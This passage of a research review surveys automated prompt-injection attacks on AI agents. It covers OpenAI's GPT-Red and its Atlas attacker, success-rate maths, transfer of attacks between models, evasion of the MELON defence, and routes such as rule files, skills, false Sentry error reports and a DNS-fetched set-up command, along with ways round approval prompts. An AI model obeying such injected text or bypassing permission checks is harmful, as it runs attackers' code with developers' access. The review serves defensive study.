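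Yin and colleagues ended the sequence before GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family, because they couldn't afford to train against it. Another stage might well have worked, since their final attacker model already succeeded against Sol in 2.9% of attempts, and a starting rate of 1.9% had been enough for Terra.

### OpenAI's browser attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model built to find weaknesses in the agent inside Atlas, the company's web browser. The agent can click, type and use websites where its user is logged in.

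OpenAI trained this attacker model by reinforcement learning. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model can revise and retest the draft several times before it commits to a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker model has an advantage over theirs.

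OpenAI says it chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack on a browser agent may succeed or fail only after a long series of actions, and reinforcement learning can handle such delayed rewards. OpenAI also says that the attacker model improves whenever training starts from a stronger language model, and that more computing power allows a wider search.

According to OpenAI, the attacker model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that the company's human testers hadn't found. In one demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used the attacks that the model found to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas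 users along with other safeguards. The company published no success rates for the attacker model, so its strength is hard to compare with that of RL-Hammer or PISmith.

### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI described a more general attacker model, GPT-Red, which started from GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent main models. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents learn at the same time. The opponents, or defenders, are language models doing ordinary tasks such as browsing, handling email or writing code. Each round has seven steps:

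1. The training program picks a scenario, with a user's task, some files and a defender.
2. It chooses a place for the injection, usually the output of a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft.
4. Automatic checks examine the final version. If it breaks the scenario's rules, GPT-Red's reward is zero.
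5. The program inserts a valid injection, and the defender continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task.
7. The training algorithm updates both models.

The fourth step matters because an attacker model will exploit any unrealistic power it has. GPT-Red could win by rewriting the defender's search tool, but a real attacker usually controls only a page the tool finds. The rules therefore let GPT-Red change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. In coding scenarios, it can edit selected project files or the output of a command.

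Self-play deals with absent rewards by starting with defenders that have weaknesses, which gives GPT-Red early successes. The defenders become harder to hijack as GPT-Red improves, so training itself produces the sequence of harder targets that Yin and colleagues had to choose by hand. In smaller trial runs, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate fall whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker found another.

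Early in training, the attacker model mostly wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treated the injected text as its own. Ye and colleagues, who studied how models confuse the roles of different texts, discovered this attack independently.

Training against one defender often led the attacker model to rely on a narrow set of tricks, much as RL-Hammer had. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment with nine defenders, injections that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker model had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. When they trained the attacker model against defenders that stayed the same, it became good at beating those defenders but did worse against new ones.

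OpenAI uses GPT-Red to strengthen its other models, and keeps it internal so that real attackers don't gain its capabilities. But Yin and colleagues point out that OpenAI has released neither the model nor the details of its training, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

### GPT-Red against a coding agent and a vending machine

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a Codex terminal agent that used GPT-5.4 mini. The test had ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't seen in training. GPT-Red could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from one to another. For comparison, the researchers gave the same tools to GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from. They ran each attacker three times.

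Both attackers made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones using less text. Since the two had the same starting model and tools, the gap is good evidence that the training helped. It is weaker evidence of how exposed Codex users were, because the test was small, OpenAI designed the scenarios, and the agent ran on one of the company's smaller models.

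The other test involved Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that builds such systems, had supplied the machine. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

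GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely matched the real machine and showed which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. Its message used false details to appear to come from a trusted administrator. A harness that checked the sender's identity separately, instead of leaving the model to infer it from text, might have blocked the attack.

Few outside attackers would have such an accurate copy of a private system to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and said in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that new safeguards were being tested.

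## Why does automation raise success rates, and by how much?

GPT-Red practised on a close copy of the vending machine it attacked. Few attackers can do that, but automation helps the rest too. A program can make more attempts at each target, attack more targets with little extra effort, learn from feedback, reuse an attack on one model against another, and revise it quickly after a defence changes. Most experiments combine several of these advantages, so how much each one raises success rates is uncertain.

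### More attempts at each target

Persistence helps even when single attempts rarely work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking protected language models. 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and so fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that all $k$ fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

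$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this gives about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A program can make 500 attempts overnight, while most people would give up long before that.

Real attempts are usually not independent in this way. In the curriculum study by Yin and colleagues, the final attacker model had an ASR of 18.3% against GPT-5.6 Terra. The formula predicts

$$1-(1-0.183)^{10} \approx 86.7\%$$

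for ten attempts, but the measured ASR@10 was 45.0%.

The likely reason is that some cases are much easier than others. As an illustration, suppose that 45% of the cases yield to each attempt 41% of the time and the other 55% never yield. Then

$$\text{ASR} = 0.45 \times 0.41 \approx 18\%, \qquad \text{ASR@}10 = 0.45 \times (1-0.59^{10}) \approx 45\%.$$

Both figures are close to the measured ones. Ten attempts break nearly all the vulnerable cases and none of the others. More generally, when cases differ in difficulty, the formula overestimates ASR@$k$ if it uses the average $p$, because many successes are repeats on cases that an earlier attempt already broke.

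Other mixtures would fit these two figures as well, and the real cases probably don't fall neatly into two groups. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Yin and colleagues also reported a success rate of 5.7% within five attempts. A two-group mixture that matches the model's ASR of 2.9% and ASR@10 of 7.3% predicts 6.8%. Some cases must therefore have had a small chance of success on each attempt and succeeded only in later ones.

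A large public competition shows the same clustering. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this in its final reply. The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, yielded to 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 320 for each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, people should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Part of that gap may arise because people spread their attempts unevenly.

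Repetition also can't raise the success rate if $p$ is zero. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. The coding result doesn't prove that $p$ was zero, since a true rate of 1% would produce no successes in 200 independent attempts about 13% of the time.

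### More targets at low cost

If some targets are easy to compromise and others almost never are, an attacker who can change targets does better to switch early. In the two-group illustration, a target that has resisted ten attempts has less than a 1% chance of being vulnerable. An eleventh attempt on it would succeed about 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% for a first attempt on a new target.

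An attacker with 100 attempts would hijack about 18 targets by trying 100 targets once each, but only about seven by trying each target up to ten times and moving on after a success. These estimates assume that switching targets takes no extra time or effort and that real projects vary as much as the test cases, which all used the same model but had different tasks and goals. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company can't switch targets, though they may be able to try a different file or goal.

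For $n$ targets with an average success rate of $p$, the expected number of hijackings is $np$, whether or not the outcomes are independent. At 0.5%, planting text in 1,000 projects would hijack five agents on average, if one agent read each text once. Successes would probably come in clusters, because many projects use the same few models and harnesses. The real rate may be lower. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because their competitors could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

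Automation lowers the cost of attacking each extra target. If developing an attacker model costs $C$ and writing one more injection costs $c$, the cost per target for $n$ targets is $C/n + c$, which falls towards $c$ as $n$ grows. For a trained attacker model, $c$ is the cost of generating a short text. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used 156 hours of data-centre GPU time to train an attacker model called Slingshot, which is within reach of a small group. Slingshot gets another AI agent to misuse its tools by conversing with it, which is closer to jailbreaking than to injection, but the training method is similar.

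Methods that search separately for each target have a higher $c$. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an attacking agent that reduces $c$ by keeping a library of strategies and reusing them on new targets. Attacking a single case still typically takes several rounds of queries. According to the paper, this made it too expensive to search automatically for the best agent design, so the agent was designed by hand.

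### Learning from feedback

An attacker can raise $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by learning from earlier results, but not by repeating the same attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran an evolutionary search on AgentDojo with up to 800 queries per scenario and compared it with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack wording.

| Target, without added defences | Fixed wording | Search | Median queries to first success |
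|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of making more attempts, because the search could try hundreds of texts and the fixed attack had only one.

Yin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing their small attacker model before and after training, with the same instructions and ten attempts per case. On AgentDojo, which they hadn't used in training, the untrained model never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, while the trained one had an ASR@10 of 29.9%. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, an attacker model trained up to that target reached 72.5%, and the untrained one again scored zero. Because both versions had the same number of attempts, the difference comes from training,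 which itself used many attempts on other cases.

Slingshot's results show how learning can replace repeated attempts. On difficult tasks that it hadn't seen in training, its success rate against an open model rose from 1.7% to 67.0%. On the tasks it could solve, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

Feedback also seems to matter more as models improve. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that adapted to the models' answers accounted for most of the successes, while fixed disguises almost never worked. These attacks were jailbreaks, and prompt injections may behave differently.

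The gain can also be modest. RedCodeAgent, the attacking agent that chooses among several jailbreak tools, succeeded on 72.5% of test cases against one open coding agent. For comparison, Guo and colleagues tried a plain request and four jailbreak methods in turn, and at least one of the five worked in 68.6% of cases. Choosing tools based on past results therefore added about four percentage points and cut the average time per case from 150 seconds to 121.

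### Transfer between models

An attacker often doesn't know which model a coding agent uses, or lacks the resources to train against it. Attacks that transfer between models make this less of an obstacle. Yin and colleagues tested the attacker model they had trained up to GPT-5.6 Terra on six other models, without further training.

| New target | Fixed wording, ASR | Trained attacker, ASR | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
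|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

SecOPD is a training method meant to make a model resist adaptive attacks. The attacker model had an ASR@10 of 45.0% against Terra itself and did slightly better against GPT-6 Luna, a model from a newer generation.

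These averages combine kinds of task with very different success rates. Against GPT-6 Luna, ASR@10 was 80.0% on the GitHub cases, 47.0% on daily-life cases and 15.0% on shopping cases. The attacker model had trained on the GitHub cases, though never with GPT-6 Luna as the target, so the 80.0% measures transfer to a new model but not to new tasks. A real attacker can also choose familiar tasks, so the 80.0% may be relevant to an attacker who targets only coding agents.

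In this experiment, the attacker model wrote new text for every case. Finished texts can also work on other models, but how often they do depends heavily on which model they first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One template, used with small changes in 63 attacks, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

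It is therefore better to develop an attack against a robust model and then use it on weaker ones, though this takes more work because robust models provide few successes to learn from. An attacker who practises only on a weak open model may produce text that fails on the best commercial ones. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) note that their attacker models, trained against small open models, did not seem to transfer easily to frontier models.

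### Revising an attack after a defence changes

An attacker with an automated search can run it again whenever a developer adds a defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested an automated search, in which a language model rewrites the injections, against a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the outside text must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the rewriting model had no description of the defence. When Nasr and colleagues added one, the rewriting model soon found texts that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

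Attackers can also get better at attacking a new version of a model by training against the old one. Meta said that Muse Spark 1.3 resisted prompt injection better than Muse Spark 1.2, and the results of Yin and colleagues agree. The attacker model trained up to GPT-5.6 Terra had an ASR@10 of 35.5% on version 1.2 and 22.0% on version 1.3. Yin and colleagues then trained it further, against version 1.2 only, and its ASR@10 rose to 82.3% on that version and 73.9% on version 1.3.

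Both experiments show that automated revision needs little human effort, but they don't measure how much faster it is than manual revision, because neither timed a human attacker on the same job. The researchers could also query their targets as often as they liked, which an outside attacker may not be able to do.

### Programs compared with people

Three studies compare automated attacks with human ones directly, and their results differ.

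| Test | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible challenges (Mulla and colleagues) | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| 29 AgentDojo scenarios (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% together; 75% for the best individual | 69% |
| Competition scenarios with GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 13% | 84% |

Users who relied only on automation solved the largest share of Crucible challenges, 76.9%, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. But the way the study sorted users may exaggerate the benefit of automation. It labelled any session with over 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after a few tries counted as a manual attacker. Users who can write an attack script may also be more skilled to begin with. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people working by hand found solutions about five times faster.

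People did better than the program in the second study, but it compared the combined results of many people with a single run of the program. Up to about 500 entrants worked on each of the 29 scenarios, and a scenario counted as broken if any entrant succeeded. The program ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it a lot, because its results varied widely from run to run. Of the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one beat the program and two did worse. The program was an evolutionary search from 2025 and lacked the training that later attacker models received.

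GPT-Red shows the largest advantage of a program over people. OpenAI rebuilt the competition by Dziemian and colleagues and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red hadn't trained on. It found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Skill isn't the only reason for the gap, because a program can make more attempts than people can in the same time. GPT-5.1 also joined the original competition at the start of its last wave. If OpenAI's human figure comes from that competition, it may be low partly because people had less time with this model than with the others, but that alone can't easily explain a gap of 71 percentage points.

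Crowds of people can be very effective against weaker targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100% across a range of models in an earlier public competition. Automation is therefore most useful against robust targets, or when an attacker can't recruit hundreds of people.

### Where automated or injected text added little

Some experiments found no benefit from injection. Guo and colleagues tested whether a fixed injection would make an open coding agent more likely to carry out risky commands. They put a harmless programming question and a standard phrase about ignoring earlier instructions in front of each request. The average success rate was 53.25% with the injection and 54.44% without it. Refusals fell from 18.5% to 13.5%, which implies that failed executions rose from about 27% to 33%. This is good evidence against relying on a stock phrase,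 particularly when an agent already obeys more than half of the direct requests, but the experiment didn't test an attack that adapts.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, June 2026) tested an automated attack on browser agents. A lightweight program added random strings of tokens to hand-written injections and kept the best string so far. It had five queries for each combination of task and starting text, and the whole experiment cost about $10. The attack failed in all 100 runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

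Five queries leave little room to learn, especially when every reward is zero. If the runs were independent, 100 failures would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The program used AutoInject's published code, but only the simple random search that its developers use for comparison, without the trained attacker model. Saban warns that the result doesn't cover fully trained attacker models or larger budgets.

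Saban attributes the high success rates in earlier papers largely to wording found by reinforcement learning. The study supports this only indirectly, because the hand-written attacks failed in all 140 multi-step browser tests that Saban counted as valid, and the study's automated attack did no better.

Hand-written text succeeded much more often against the same two models when they worked as coding agents. Saban put instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. The best hand-written method succeeded in all 40 trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The average success rates across all the methods tried on each model were 33% and 67%, respectively. An attacker who finds such a weakness doesn't need automation to exploit it.

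Published methods also may not work as well in other settings. In May 2026, Shah and colleagues reported difficulty reproducing AutoInject's results in their own setting. AutoInject's published examples were gibberish, whereas ordinary hand-written injections succeeded 82–88% of the time on the same targets. They therefore gave their attacker model hand-written examples to start from. After training, it succeeded in nearly 100% of cases against models without added defences, with eight attempts per case.

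Their test was much simpler than an attack on a coding agent. The model answered a single message without using any tools, and the attack succeeded if the answer began with a chosen word. Their difficulty shows that a method tuned for one setting may need reworking in another, but not that AutoInject's results on AgentDojo were wrong. It also shows that automated attacks need to be compared with hand-written text. When hand-written text already succeeds 82–88% of the time, automation can add at most 12 to 18 percentage points.

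## How does injected text become commands on a developer's machine?

To run a command on a developer's machine through a coding agent, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the route from an imported file to the developer's terminal. The route has five steps, and the attack fails if any of them fails.

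1. The attacker controls some text that an agent may read. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue on most public projects, but changing a project's files takes a maintainer's approval or a stolen account.
2. The agent loads the text. The harness loads rule files automatically, while most other text enters the prompt only if the task leads the agent to it.
3. The model treats the text as part of its task and requests a command.
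4. The harness permits the command, either because its rules allow it or because the user approves it.
5. The command runs with useful rights. Under a developer's own account it may reach passwords and private code, but in a sandbox with no network or credentials it may achieve little.

Once the text is in place, the chance that the command runs is

$$P(\text{runs}) = P(\text{loaded}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{loaded}) \times P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{followed}).$$

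If an agent loads the injected text in 90% of sessions, the model follows it 20% of the time, and the harness permits half of the resulting commands, the overall success rate is 9%. Many experiments set one or two of these factors to 100%, for example by placing the text where the agent will certainly read it or by turning off approval. This is one reason published success rates differ so much.

### Entry points and how far agents trust them

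In their January 2026 review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot sort indirect injections by how the text reaches the agent. It may come from the repository, documentation or a web page, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The table below reorders these entry points roughly by how much an agent trusts them, from most to least.

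| Entry point | Who can write the text | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule files | Maintainers, and anyone whose published rules they copy | Automatically, as standing instructions |
| Skills and plugins | Anyone who publishes one that the developer installs | As instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts |
| Repository files | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | When the agent opens or runs them |
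| Issues and comments | On most public projects, anyone with an account | When the agent sorts, answers or works on them |
| Tool output and error reports | Anyone who can send data to the connected service | As the result of a tool call |

Injected instructions can succeed much more often when they are in a rule file that the agent trusts. The automated red-teaming project *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Codex, ordinary indirect injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases, while instructions in AGENTS.md succeeded in 63.3%. On Claude Code, the rates were 16.7% for ordinary injections and 13.3% for CLAUDE.md, so the rule file gave the attacker no advantage. Each rule-file result comes from only 30 cases. Resisting injections may also have made Claude Code less useful, since it completed only 36.7% of its users' tasks during the ordinary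 injections, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

Skills resemble the third-party packages that programmers install, as *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out, but they mix code with instructions. Publishing one takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, according to Liu and colleagues (2026). How often hostile skills succeed depends heavily on how the attacker disguises them. In *PhantomSkill* (2026), plain malicious instructions never worked, but hostile code blended into a skill's normal scripts succeeded in 58.8% of tests. Saban's hand-written instructions did much better than those plain ones, so the *PhantomSkill* result doesn't mean that agents reliably ignore text in skills. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents based on Gemini and Qwen models and found success rates above 67% even for the least successful group of attack types.

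The likely victim of an injection on GitHub depends on where the attacker puts it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that maintainers write a project's README and visitors' agents read it, whereas strangers write issues and the maintainers' agents read them. GitHub's web pages also hide some text, such as HTML comments, that agents usually receive. A maintainer can therefore see only an ordinary bug report when reading an issue that contains an attack visible to the agent.

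### The review's headline rate

Maloyan and Namiot's abstract puts the success rate of adaptive attacks against state-of-the-art defences above 85%, but the underlying figures support a weaker claim. One comes from MCPSecBench, which tried 17 types of attack on agents that use MCP and found that over 85% of the types compromised at least one platform. An attack type that worked on one product and failed on all the others would count towards that figure, so it doesn't measure how likely a given attempt is to succeed.

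The other evidence is a table of results for six injection detectors, which the review attributes to Nasr and colleagues. Adaptive attacks got past the detectors 78% to 93% of the time, with an average of about 86%, but only three of the six rates are above 85%. Detectors are only one kind of defence, and most of these six weren't designed specifically for coding agents.

The review also misreports results from AIShellJack, a large experiment on coding agents. It gives 84% as the success rate for data theft and 41% as the rate for attacks that leave lasting changes. In the original study, those figures are the highest and lowest rates among combinations of editor, model and project. Data theft had the lowest average success rate of the study's 11 attack categories, at 55.6%. The review's classification is useful, but its rates need checking against the original papers.

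### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack to measure how often agents turn injected text into commands. They based their tests on a public library of small scripts that security teams use to check whether their monitoring software detects intruders. Each script matches a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. From these scripts, they created 314 test injections covering 70 techniques, such as searching for passwords, creating user accounts and scheduling programs to run later.

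Most of Liu and colleagues' injections described an action and left the agent to work out the command. The researchers removed words that revealed hostile intent and presented each action as a required debugging step. They inserted the reworded injections into five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each file with an open-source project. A script opened the project in one of two editors, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran over the next three minutes.

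The editors were Cursor, which is built around AI, and Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot. In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor chooses the model, the attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues compared Auto mode with four other set-ups on one of the five projects.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto mode | 83.4% |
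| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The harness made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot. In Cursor it was more vulnerable than Claude Sonnet 4, but in Copilot it was less vulnerable, so these results can't show which model is safer in general.

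In a smaller test on Cursor, Liu and colleagues used 20 of the injections to find out why they worked. Changing the user's request had little effect, and 15 to 19 of the 20 still worked, even when the user didn't mention the rule file. The attacker's wording mattered much more. None of the injections worked once the researchers stopped presenting the action as compulsory, although 17 still worked without the debugging excuse.

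The agents sometimes improved on their instructions. When told to look for cloud credentials, Cursor's agent first searched the whole disk and then narrowed the search to the home folder. An attacker writing a conventional malicious script would have had to plan for that change.

Several features of the experiment probably raised its success rates. Both editors ran commands automatically and had empty lists of forbidden commands, so no attack needed approval. The scoring was also lenient. A test could count as a success if the agent's commands matched a fifth of the expected command's parts, or even less if the match went beyond routine set-up. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the agent had carried out the full action in 89.6% of the successes. If that share applied everywhere, the success rates of 41% to 84% would fall to roughly 37% to 75%.

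Some of the tests also included requests for routine developer tasks, such as listing a system's settings. These exploratory tests succeeded 91.1% of the time on average in Cursor's Auto mode. A model has little reason to refuse such requests, though the information may help an attacker.

Each test ran only once, and the models date from 2025. But the injections used fixed, simple wording, and a trained attacker model might have done better against the same agents.

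### Getting past the permission check

With automatic execution off, an attacker has to get a command approved or bypass the approval step. Liu and colleagues tried to bypass it by telling the agent to put the hostile command in one of the project's source files. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file the agent wrote contained the malicious pattern. The command would then run when the developer ran the program, without needing approval through the harness. The 88.2% figure doesn't show how many of the commands would have worked, because it only counts what the agent wrote.

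Flaws in the harness can also let an attacker skip approval. Maloyan and Namiot describe one in GitHub Copilot, which could edit its own settings. An injection in an issue or a code comment could make the agent turn on automatic approval, and later commands would run without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to make that change.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 article lists similar flaws in other products. In Claude Code, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the developer saw the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Anthropic has acknowledged this flaw. Until version 2.3, Cursor let some commands built into the terminal bypass its list of permitted commands. Companies can fix such flaws one at a time, but it is harder to protect a user who approves a harmless-looking command without knowing what it will do.

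### Agentjacking through error reports

In June 2026, Tenet Security, in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, demonstrated an attack it calls agentjacking. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that report errors to Sentry include a key for sending them, which anyone can find in the page's code. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes the steps, which in outline are:

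1. The attacker uses the public key to send Sentry a false error report, formatted to look as if it includes Sentry's own repair advice.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors.
3. The agent fetches the reports through MCP, and the false one enters its prompt.
4. The model mistakes the attacker's text for Sentry's advice and requests the command it recommends.
5. The attacker's code runs with the developer's rights.

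Tenet reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests of agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

This can happen even though tool output has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, because the hierarchy mainly settles conflicts between instructions. The false report doesn't openly conflict with anything, since the developer asked for a fix and the report appears to offer one.

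The permission check may have done more than the models to stop the attack. *Every Step Was Authorized*, a blog post by the company Propelex, says the attack failed only because some agents happened to ask before running unfamiliar commands. If that is right, the models followed the false advice in nearly every test.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept false reports, but only those whose developers also connect a coding agent to Sentry are vulnerable to this attack, so the number of people at risk is less clear. Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on its planted reports in controlled testing, but CPO Magazine wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

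Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter that blocks one string, which an attacker can probably avoid by changing the wording. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". That position has some merit, because Sentry has to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry recommends middleware (software that sits between the service and the agent) and that Tenet has released a free configuration as a defence.

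### A repository with no malicious code

Later that month, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) showed how an attacker could hijack Claude Code without putting the malicious command anywhere in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems.

The project looks normal. Its notes include a set-up command for new users, and the software won't start until they run it. The set-up script looks up a value in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and runs whatever comes back. The attacker stores the malicious command there and can replace it at any time without changing the repository.

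In the demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed the software, hit the error and ran the set-up command that the error message recommended. This gave the attacker a live command line on the developer's machine, with the same access to keys and files as the developer's account. The developer saw only two routine messages about the set-up.

The agent didn't have to disobey its user or follow an obviously suspicious instruction. Requiring approval for each command might not have helped either, because the developer would have seen only an ordinary set-up command. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore want agents to show everything such a command will run, including scripts and anything they download. They also advise developers to treat set-up instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code. Their post includes no reply from Anthropic.

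A scanner couldn't find the final command in the repository, but it could flag a script that downloads text and runs it, so Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack seems too strong. A person who followed the same instructions would also be hacked. The agent's main effect is to make this more likely, because it works through the set-up without stopping to read the script. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

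### How the user's task changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents run hostile code hidden in a project. They altered a test or configuration file in each of 20 real open-source projects so that running it would steal a secret. In half of the runs, that file contained the hostile code, and in the other half it called a script stored deeper in the project. An attack succeeded if the planted secret reached a fake server. The main experiment had 1,920 runs, all on Codex with GPT-5.4.

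| User's request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

A poisoned test file has an effect only if the agent runs it. An agent asked to run the tests is likely to do so, but an agent fixing a bug reads and runs files more selectively and may never reach the hostile code. This probably explains why the user's request mattered so much here and so little in AIShellJack, where the injected text was in a rule file that enters the prompt whatever the task is.

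The agents were also less likely to warn the user about the hostile code when running tests than when installing the project. Running the tests also had the highest attack success rate and the lowest warning rate in each of the smaller experiments, which covered GPT-5.5, another coding agent called OpenCode, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Zhu and colleagues also gave some agents explicit security rules, such as not to run unverified code. These agents warned their users more often, but the attacks didn't clearly succeed less often, in many cases because the warning came after the code had run. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this: that the agent stopped work sooner, and that it explored the project more thoroughly.

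### Attacks on newer models

Attacks on 2026 models often have lower success rates than AIShellJack's, but the tests differ too much to show how far models have improved. *AutoRedClaw*'s 63.3% success rate for AGENTS.md on Codex is close to some of AIShellJack's rates, and Tenet's 85% is slightly above AIShellJack's highest.

Whether an injection succeeds also depends on its goal. In Chen and colleagues' test of the Claude Code harness, fixed injections achieved only one of the nine goals. Injections that an attacker model had repeatedly revised achieved all three goals that involved leaking information and two of the three that involved a one-off action. They only partly achieved the three that required lasting changes to files.

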